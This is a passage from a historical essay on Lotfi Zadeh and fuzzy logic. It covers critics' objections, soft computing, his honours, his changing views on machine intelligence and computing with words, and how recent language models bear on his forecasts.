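Rudolf Kalman was harder to dismiss than most critics because he was a leading figure in the state-space theory that Zadeh had taught. He said Zadeh's proposals could be "severely, ferociously, even brutally criticized from a technical point of view" and linked their appeal to the permissive politics of the time. Cosby quotes him in *How Great was Lotfi Zadeh?* as calling fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness" that led to "socially appealing slogans" without hard scientific work.

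The remark about politics is an insult that proves nothing, but there is a serious argument behind it. In Kalman's kind of control theory, an engineer writes a model of the plant and proves that the controller will keep it stable over a stated range of conditions. Assilian's rules had no such guarantee. When a participant named Hammond raised this problem at the 1976 workshop, Mamdani answered that stability proofs apply to a model, which never matches the plant exactly, and that commonsense rules could not make a system run away. He admitted that it might oscillate, but thought tuning would fix that. His point about models is fair, but his trust in common sense is less justified, since sensible rules can give bad results when a plant responds late. For example, someone who turns up the heat because a slow shower is still cold may be scalded when the hot water arrives. Control theorists later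 proved stability for some fuzzy controllers by starting from a model.

William Kahan, a specialist in computer arithmetic, was Zadeh's colleague and friend at Berkeley. Lipton was in the audience when Kahan interrupted Zadeh's talk to new graduate students. Kahan said that it might be all right to work on fuzzy sets in the privacy of one's basement, but not to expose young minds to them. Zadeh thanked him and went on.

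Kahan argued in Phoenix in 1994 that a scientific idea must contain "the germ of a refutation", and that fuzzy logic contains no claim anyone could refute. When a fuzzy controller works, its designers credit fuzzy logic, but when it fails, they change the rules or the membership functions rather than question the theory.

He also had practical objections. Engineers build a conventional controller in parts and test each part against a specification. With a fuzzy controller, he said, they can do little but try all the inputs and see whether the outputs are satisfactory. Worse, a fuzzy controller averages contradictory information, so nobody has a reason to resolve the contradiction. If one rule tells a car to pass an obstacle on the left and another tells it to pass on the right, the average steers the car straight into the obstacle.

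Zadeh replied that any system of rules can contain contradictions. In a fuzzy system all the rules act at once, each with its own weight, so one bad rule does limited damage. He described a demonstration by Takeshi Yamakawa, whose controller balanced a pendulum with seven rules and kept balancing it after he disabled two. Kahan suggested that the controller may never have needed those two. A pendulum is also a favourable example, because a compromise between two pushes is usually a reasonable push, whereas for the car a compromise is the worst choice.

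Zadeh's best answer to Kahan's point about refutation was to compare writing fuzzy rules to translation. An engineer translates a human solution into fuzzy rules, and a translator isn't responsible for the content of the text. This largely concedes Kahan's point, but the concession matters little, because the z-transform isn't a refutable claim about the world either, and engineers judge it by what they can do with it.

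Kahan's test counts more heavily against the larger claims Zadeh made for his methods. In the same conversation, Zadeh said that no other methodology could formulate the rules for driving across an intersection. Kahan knew of no evidence for this and thought he could design a vehicle to do it himself. Zadeh's claim was refutable, and driverless taxis have refuted it by crossing intersections without depending on fuzzy rules.

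Zadeh usually defended fuzzy logic by pointing to products that used it. Engineers at Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Siemens had built and tested fuzzy systems, while the critics only said they could do as well by other means. This defence had some force, because Zadeh could name several companies that were using fuzzy logic for heating and air conditioning. Kahan estimated that a fuzzy controller for a simple gas furnace could cost a thousand times as much to design as a conventional one, but he had no such project to cite.

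But sales show only that a product works well enough and that people want it. "Fuzzy" was a selling point in Japan, and John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, dismissed the whole thing as an advertising gimmick. To show that fuzzy logic made a product better, someone would have to compare it with a conventional controller that had the same sensors and was developed with as much care. The British Steel trial came closer to such a comparison, and its two controllers performed about equally.

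Even a clear win for fuzzy control would not show that vagueness consists of degrees between 0 and 1, since Gaines got the same steam-engine controller from probability. Mamdani agreed, and in 2009 he was still warning that fuzzy control was no "experimental proof of the correctness of fuzzy logic". The products did show that a few rough rules from an experienced operator are enough to run many machines well, which few control engineers believed in 1973.

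### Soft computing

Around 1990 Zadeh began to present fuzzy logic as one of a group of methods. He used the term "soft computing" for the joint use of fuzzy logic, neural networks, genetic algorithms and probabilistic methods. They shared the principle that precision and certainty take resources to achieve, and that one should not seek more of them than a problem requires.

The fan can show what each contributes:

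- Fuzzy logic supplies rules that a person can write and read.
- A neural network adjusts many numerical weights to fit examples, so it could learn from the times when someone overrides the fan.
- A genetic algorithm varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best, so it could search for the temperature at which "hot" should begin.
- Probabilistic methods could estimate how likely it is that anyone will be home at six.

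Zadeh was frank that fuzzy logic needed the others because it cannot learn from a blank slate. He told Woehr about two backgammon programs. Hans Berliner wrote one with exact rules, and it reached championship quality after he made them fuzzy. Gerald Tesauro at IBM gave the other only the board and the legal moves, and it learned to play at the same level by itself. Zadeh said fuzzy logic could do "nothing" in a case like Tesauro's.

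Fuzzy control is now an ordinary engineering technique, and engineers often use another method to choose its numerical settings. In a typical example published in 2026, Abushokor, Abdalhadi and Mysorewala used a genetic algorithm to tune the fuzzy controller of a simulated robot arm. Inderscience's *A fuzzy approach for a smooth operator* (2026) reports that the controller reduced the average error in the arm's movements by 89 per cent compared with conventional feedback control, and remained stable under changes that the earlier approaches could not handle. How much of the improvement is due to the fuzzy rules depends on how carefully the team tuned the conventional controller. The next step is to test the fuzzy controller on a real arm. Kosheleva and Kreinovich, two of Zadeh's longtime associates, observe in *Lessons about Science and Life from Lotfi Zadeh* that most of the successful application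 papers at recent fuzzy conferences combine fuzzy methods with genetic and neural ones.

In 1991 Zadeh founded the Berkeley Initiative in Soft Computing (BISC) to develop and promote this combination of methods. He was its chairman and director, and it gave him a base after he officially retired. He did much of his own promotion while travelling, and by 1996 he had collected two million frequent-flyer miles in thirteen years of conferences and lectures, according to Azerbaijan International's *Lotfi Zadeh Awarded Prestigious Japanese Prize* (1996). Kosheleva and Kreinovich remember him giving about a talk a week, with more than two hundred slides ready in case someone asked about a detail. In debates he disarmed opponents by admitting the limits of his ideas and the advantages of theirs, which often encouraged listeners to combine the two. He was still busy with BISC when he died on 6 September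 2017, aged ninety-six, as his colleagues recorded for the University of California Academic Senate.

### Honours

Zadeh won his first major prize for fuzzy logic, the Honda Prize, in Japan in 1989, two years after the Sendai subway opened. In accepting it, he said the fuzzy set had had "an upsetting effect on the established order". The IEEE, which had honoured him in 1973 largely for running his department, gave him its Medal of Honor in 1995 for developing fuzzy logic "and its many diverse applications". A year later he became the first non-Japanese winner of the Okawa Prize, for contributions to information science.

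The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia awarded Zadeh a Benjamin Franklin Medal in 2009. The BBVA Foundation in Spain gave him its 2012 Frontiers of Knowledge Award in information and communication technologies, and the jury mentioned the use of fuzzy logic in video cameras, washing machines, automatic trains and wastewater plants. Other people held thousands of patents on such inventions, but Zadeh held none on fuzzy logic and told Woehr that he had never thought of applying for one.

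Zadeh's last major honour, the Golden Goose Award, was posthumous. It goes to publicly funded American research that sounded odd or useless but turned out to matter. The name is a reply to the Golden Fleece awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave between 1975 and 1988 to ridicule research he considered a waste of public money. Lipton notes that Zadeh's work once drew Proxmire's attention as a possible Golden Fleece winner.

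## Zadeh on machine intelligence, 1950–2017

Zadeh wrote about thinking machines for longer than he wrote about fuzzy sets, and over that time he reversed his view of what such machines need. In 1949 he moderated a debate on digital computers at Columbia. The speakers were Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory; Francis Murray, a mathematician; and Edmund Berkeley, the author of the popular book *Giant Brains*. The next year Zadeh published "Thinking Machines" in the student magazine that later carried his "System Theory".

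Alan Turing proposed his test in the same year. In its usual form, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing preferred this test to asking whether machines think, because "thinking" is hard to define. Zadeh, who hadn't seen Turing's article, did define the word.

### The admissions machine

Zadeh defined a thinking machine as a device that reaches a decision through "evaluation and selection". His simplest example, which Seising (2013) recounts in *Science Visions, Science Fiction and the Roots of Computational Intelligence*, was a tic-tac-toe player that Robert Haufe had built at Caltech. This relay machine ranked the nine squares by strategic value and filled the best empty one, which was enough to meet Zadeh's low standard. Zadeh also counted the new digital computers UNIVAC and BINAC as thinking machines, but not MIT's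 differential analyser, a machine for solving equations, because it made only trivial decisions.

Zadeh then imagined Columbia in 1965, with an "Electronic Admissions Director" in place of the admissions office. Secretaries turn each application into a list of numbers, one for the applicant's IQ, another for personal character, and so on. From these the machine calculates the probabilities of various outcomes and applies rules such as these:

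- Accept if the chance of earning a degree is above 60 per cent.
- Reject if the chance of failing the first year is above 20 per cent.

An applicant with a 65 per cent chance of a degree and a 25 per cent chance of failing the first year satisfies both rules, so the machine would have to both accept and reject them. Neither rule covers an applicant with chances of 50 and 10 per cent. Zadeh meant the rules only as samples, but they show how far he then was from fuzzy sets. He used a number to represent someone's character, and the difference between 59.9 and 60.1 per cent could decide whether a student got in.

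He expected such machines to be commonplace in ten or twenty years and was sure that thinking machines would play a major role in future wars. Mathematicians were doing most of the advanced work, and he wanted engineers to catch up by learning the necessary mathematics. He told them that symbolic logic was the most important field.

### Against symbolic logic

In a 1968 article, Zadeh described "fuzzy algorithms", which contain instructions such as "if x is large, increase y by several units". People follow such instructions when they cook from a recipe or park a car. The article had no theorems, and he later compared himself to a composer who hums a tune and leaves the rest to others.

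In 1970 he gave a paper in Bordeaux called "Fuzzy Languages and their Relation to Human and Machine Intelligence". He now knew Turing's article, but he thought the philosophical question was becoming less urgent than the practical one of whether people could rely on computers to decide on promotions and dismissals, diagnose illnesses, prescribe treatments or formulate military strategy. He wanted to understand the limits of machine judgement, whereas in 1950 he had cheerfully imagined a machine running an admissions office.

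He attributed those limits to the computer's need for exact data and instructions. The brain, in his view, works with fuzzy concepts and takes advantage of the fact that many problems don't require an exact solution. A programmer could partly overcome the limits by storing a fuzzy set as a table of degrees of membership, but Zadeh considered this only a first step. In a passage that Seising quotes, he wrote that it was "quite possible" that significant advances in AI would have to wait for machines that reason in fuzzy, non-quantitative terms, much as people do.

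The founders of AI had assumed the opposite. In his proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, John McCarthy conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Zadeh thought that common sense resists such description. According to an undated report in Tech Monitor, he reasoned that people take "snow is white" to mean that snow is usually white. Predicate logic, the standard formal logic of AI at the time, needs a list of the exceptions, such as snow with soot on it, and nobody can complete that list.

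In 1994 Zadeh told Woehr that AI researchers resisted fuzzy logic because the leaders of the field had committed themselves to symbol manipulation and disliked anything numerical, including probability theory and neural networks. He also suspected self-interest, since newcomers would reduce the established researchers' share of the rewards and new methods would make their knowledge less valuable. His account of the history is broadly right, and he noticed that numerical papers were becoming more common at AI conferences. His remark about motives is less useful, because a researcher with a career to protect can still have a good objection, as Elkan did.

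In the same conversation Zadeh used summarizing a book as his example of what conventional methods could not do. He said that nobody could write a program that would read a book and summarize it, or conceive of doing so in the foreseeable future.

Zadeh also wanted a standards committee to score products on several dimensions of intelligence and combine the scores into a "machine intelligence quotient", or MIQ. He had registered the abbreviation as a trademark, hoped to make some money from it and expected it to appear in *Consumer Reports* alongside washing machines. He described it to Woehr as basically a measure of user-friendliness. Later, in the talk *Web Intelligence and Fuzzy Logic*, he gave search engines a high MIQ, with Google at the top, but said they could not answer a question by combining information from different places. Ease of use in a washing machine has little in common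 with reasoning in a search engine, and Zadeh did not explain in these remarks how a committee would put them on one scale.

### Computing with words

His 1984 article "Making Computers Think like People" set the direction for much of his later work. In 1996 he presented computing with words, a programme for calculating with statements in ordinary language instead of numbers. He thought it necessary where exact numbers are unavailable, and worthwhile where they exist but require more effort or expense than the problem justifies.

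In 2001, Zadeh set out for AI researchers his computational theory of perceptions, which ties this programme to human abilities. A golfer judges distance and force without measuring either. These perceptions are coarse because the golfer sorts distances into clumps with blurred edges, such as "near" and "far". Zadeh planned to describe perceptions in words and have the machine compute with the descriptions. He also proposed a version of his old state equations in which the inputs, states, outputs and the functions f and g were all perceptions.

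Before a machine can calculate with a sentence, someone has to translate it into exact mathematics, a step Zadeh called precisiation. *Precisiated Natural Language (PNL)* translates sentences into "generalized constraints", which limit the values a variable can take. For example, "Lily is young" constrains Lily's age, and each age is possible to the degree that it counts as young.

For a longer example, Zadeh (2006), in *A New Frontier in Computation*, planned a drive from Berkeley to Santa Barbara. It is about 10 am, and it will probably take him about two hours to get to Monterey, where he will stop for lunch. Suppose that lunch takes about an hour and the rest of the drive about five. To precisiate these phrases, let each one stand for a triangular fuzzy set:

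- "About 10 am" starts at 9:45, peaks at 10:00 and ends at 10:15.
- "About two hours" runs from 1½ to 2½ hours and peaks at 2.
- "About an hour" runs from 45 to 75 minutes and peaks at 60.
- "About five hours" runs from 4 to 6 hours and peaks at 5.

Many combinations of starting time, driving and lunch lead to the same arrival time. Each combination is only as possible as its least possible part, and an arrival time is as possible as the most possible combination that leads to it. For triangles, this means adding the starting points, the peaks and the end points. The arrival time is therefore a triangle from 4 pm to 8 pm with its peak at 6 pm, and arriving at 7 pm is possible to degree 0.5.

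Someone still had to choose the widths. The method also adds up all the possible delays, even though a slow drive to Monterey doesn't make lunch take longer. A statistician who treated the delays as independent would expect some to cancel out and would get a narrower range.

The calculation also leaves out the word "probably". In 2011, at the age of ninety, Zadeh proposed Z-numbers to deal with such words. (They have nothing to do with the z-transform.) A Z-number is a pair made of a vague value and a vague statement of its reliability, here "about two hours, probably". Suppose the drive to Monterey takes 2 hours with probability 0.5, 2¼ hours with probability 0.3 and 3 hours with probability 0.2. These times are "about two hours" to degrees 1, 0.5 and 0. The probability that the drive takes about two hours is then

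(0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.65.

If, for example, 0.65 counts as "probable" to degree 0.8, this set of probabilities fits the Z-number to degree 0.8. Many other sets fit it too, some better and some worse. Adding two Z-numbers means carrying all of these sets through the sum, which takes a lot of computation even for a simple question.

A patent on Z-numbers followed in 2013. According to Jamshdi, Kailath and colleagues (2018), in *Celebrating the Life of Lotfi A. Zadeh*, the patent led to a Maryland start-up, Z-Advanced Computing.

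### The argument of 2008

Zadeh gathered these ideas into a general argument about AI in an article for IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine. AI had made impressive progress since 1956, wrote Zadeh (2008), in *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence*, but not towards human-level intelligence. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can reason, converse and make rational decisions with information that is imprecise, uncertain and incomplete. They can also perform many physical and mental tasks without measuring or computing anything.
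2. Human-level machine intelligence requires the mechanization of both abilities, and in particular of natural language understanding.
3. AI relies largely on bivalent logic and the probability theory built on it, and these methods cannot mechanize the two abilities.
4. AI therefore needs a paradigm shift, in which it adds computing with words and precisiation to its methods.

He called human-level intelligence "a challenge that is hard to meet", not an impossible one. He described his additions as an important step towards it but did not promise that they would be enough.

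He cited what machines could not do as evidence. He thought anyone who had struggled with an automated customer service system would agree with him. The Turing test was "far beyond" existing machines, in his view, and none was likely to pass it in the foreseeable future. Translation software was nowhere near as good as human translators. He mocked a headline from the late 1940s about an electric brain that would translate foreign languages. He had quoted a very similar headline at the start of "Thinking Machines", shortly before making his own forecast about admissions offices. In a lecture that February, *Toward Human-Level Machine Intelligence*, he also said that nobody could write a program to summarize a book or automate driving in heavy city traffic.

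These failures showed that AI's methods had not worked so far. Zadeh argued that they could not work, because bivalent logic cannot represent statements that are partly true, and most statements about the real world are. But a program can use exact logic to handle inexact things. For example, his own fuzzy sets have exact membership functions, and fuzzy controllers run on chips whose switches are either on or off.

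### Language models

Three months before Zadeh's death, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. These models learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text, and further training turns them into chatbots that answer questions.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested four systems in the three-party version of the test. Questioners chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They picked it 36 per cent of the time without that persona, and picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. The questioners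 mostly made small talk, and they based their verdicts more often on style than on knowledge or reasoning. The result shows that a model with the right instructions can pass for a person in a short chat, which is less than human-level intelligence but much more than Zadeh expected.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Finnish experiment with no time limit, and the games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, since it had been trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. They also let the model write its own role prompt. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the result doesn't rule out that people can tell the two apart, or even that they are right about twice as often as wrong. When judges relied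 on language, especially colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right.

People still identify machines more often in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly. But Zadeh's forecast, which held for seventeen years, was about the Turing test, which Turing designed for text.

Zadeh's claim that nobody could write a program to summarize a book has held up less well. Any of the leading chatbots can do it, though the summary may miss things that a careful reader would notice. They also translate between dozens of languages, often well enough to replace a human translator for everyday purposes, and combine information from many sources into one answer, an ability he found missing in search engines. Anyone can ask them the question about Santa Barbara and get a sensible estimate without drawing triangles.

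Zadeh was right in 2008 that people reason well with vague information, and his emphasis on language looks prescient, because the systems that learned to handle language proved useful for many other tasks. His claim that a machine must learn to act without measurements looks weaker. Driverless taxis handle city traffic by constantly measuring and computing, so a machine can do the task without the human ability to drive without measurements.

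The main dispute is over his claim that standard methods could not do the job. Language models refute the claim as he wrote it. After the words "it was a hot", a model might give "day" a probability of 0.6 and "summer" 0.1, and the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. These are ordinary probabilities of sharp events, since the next word either is "day" or is not. The model has no membership function for "hot" and no rule for the degree to which a sentence is true. It learns from how people use the word, which is closer to Elkan's reading of degrees as probabilities.

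Zadeh's defenders can reply that his real target was symbolic AI. He had complained in 1994 that AI researchers neglected neural networks, and in the February 2008 lecture he counted "neurocomputing" and machine learning as parts of soft computing. Researchers achieved fluent machine conversation by training networks that have billions of numerical weights and treat similarity between words as a matter of degree, rather than by writing down rules and lists of exceptions. On this view, neural networks brought about the paradigm shift he had asked for.

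This is a fair defence of his criticism of symbolic AI, but not of the claim about probability. Zadeh named probability theory in the 2008 article, and he had already argued in *From Search Engines to Question Answering Systems* (2006) that methods based on it could not produce a leap in the intelligence of search engines. He did not single out neural networks as the way forward either, and told Blair in 1994 that there was "a big gap" between such systems and what goes on in people's heads. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the late 1950s, has a better claim to have foreseen what happened, because he expected the future to belong to machines that worked on "statistical, rather than logical, principles".

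A trained network may well contain something like degrees of membership. If so, it learned them from text with ordinary mathematics, whereas Zadeh concluded that AI researchers would have to add them.

### Fuzzy-logic researchers today

Some people in Zadeh's own field accepted this early. In 2018, ten years after his article appeared in IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine, a contributor to the magazine wrote that neural networks that draw inferences from text are also computing with words, "but without using fuzzy sets". The contributor also doubted that fuzzy sets could represent every word needed for reasoning.

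Others now want to combine the two approaches. In *Memories of the Future*, Kreinovich, Svitek and colleagues report that several members of a fuzzy conference's programme committee seriously proposed giving the best-paper award to a machine-learning paper that had almost nothing to do with fuzzy methods. Kreinovich and his colleagues think machine learning still needs help finding out what people want. The error of a statistical estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an accuracy of 0.1 per cent takes about a million examples. Sensors can supply a million measurements, but no one can easily collect a million survey answers about how comfortable a ride feels. Fuzzy rules can start from a few sentences by an expert.

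That argument works for a car's automatic transmission, which Kreinovich and colleagues say still uses fuzzy methods. It is less convincing for language models, which learn from text where millions of people have already described their likes and dislikes. Kreinovich and colleagues also based their case on a "drastic slowdown" in AI progress, which did not happen.

Their argument is stronger on explanation and confidence. An image classifier may label a cat as a train with 99 per cent confidence, and the user can't read the reason from its millions of weights. A fuzzy system's rules are in words, so an engineer can find the rule that caused a bad decision and change it, as Assilian did with his steam engine controller. But that controller regulated only two things, and nobody has written a readable set of rules that enables a machine to hold a conversation.
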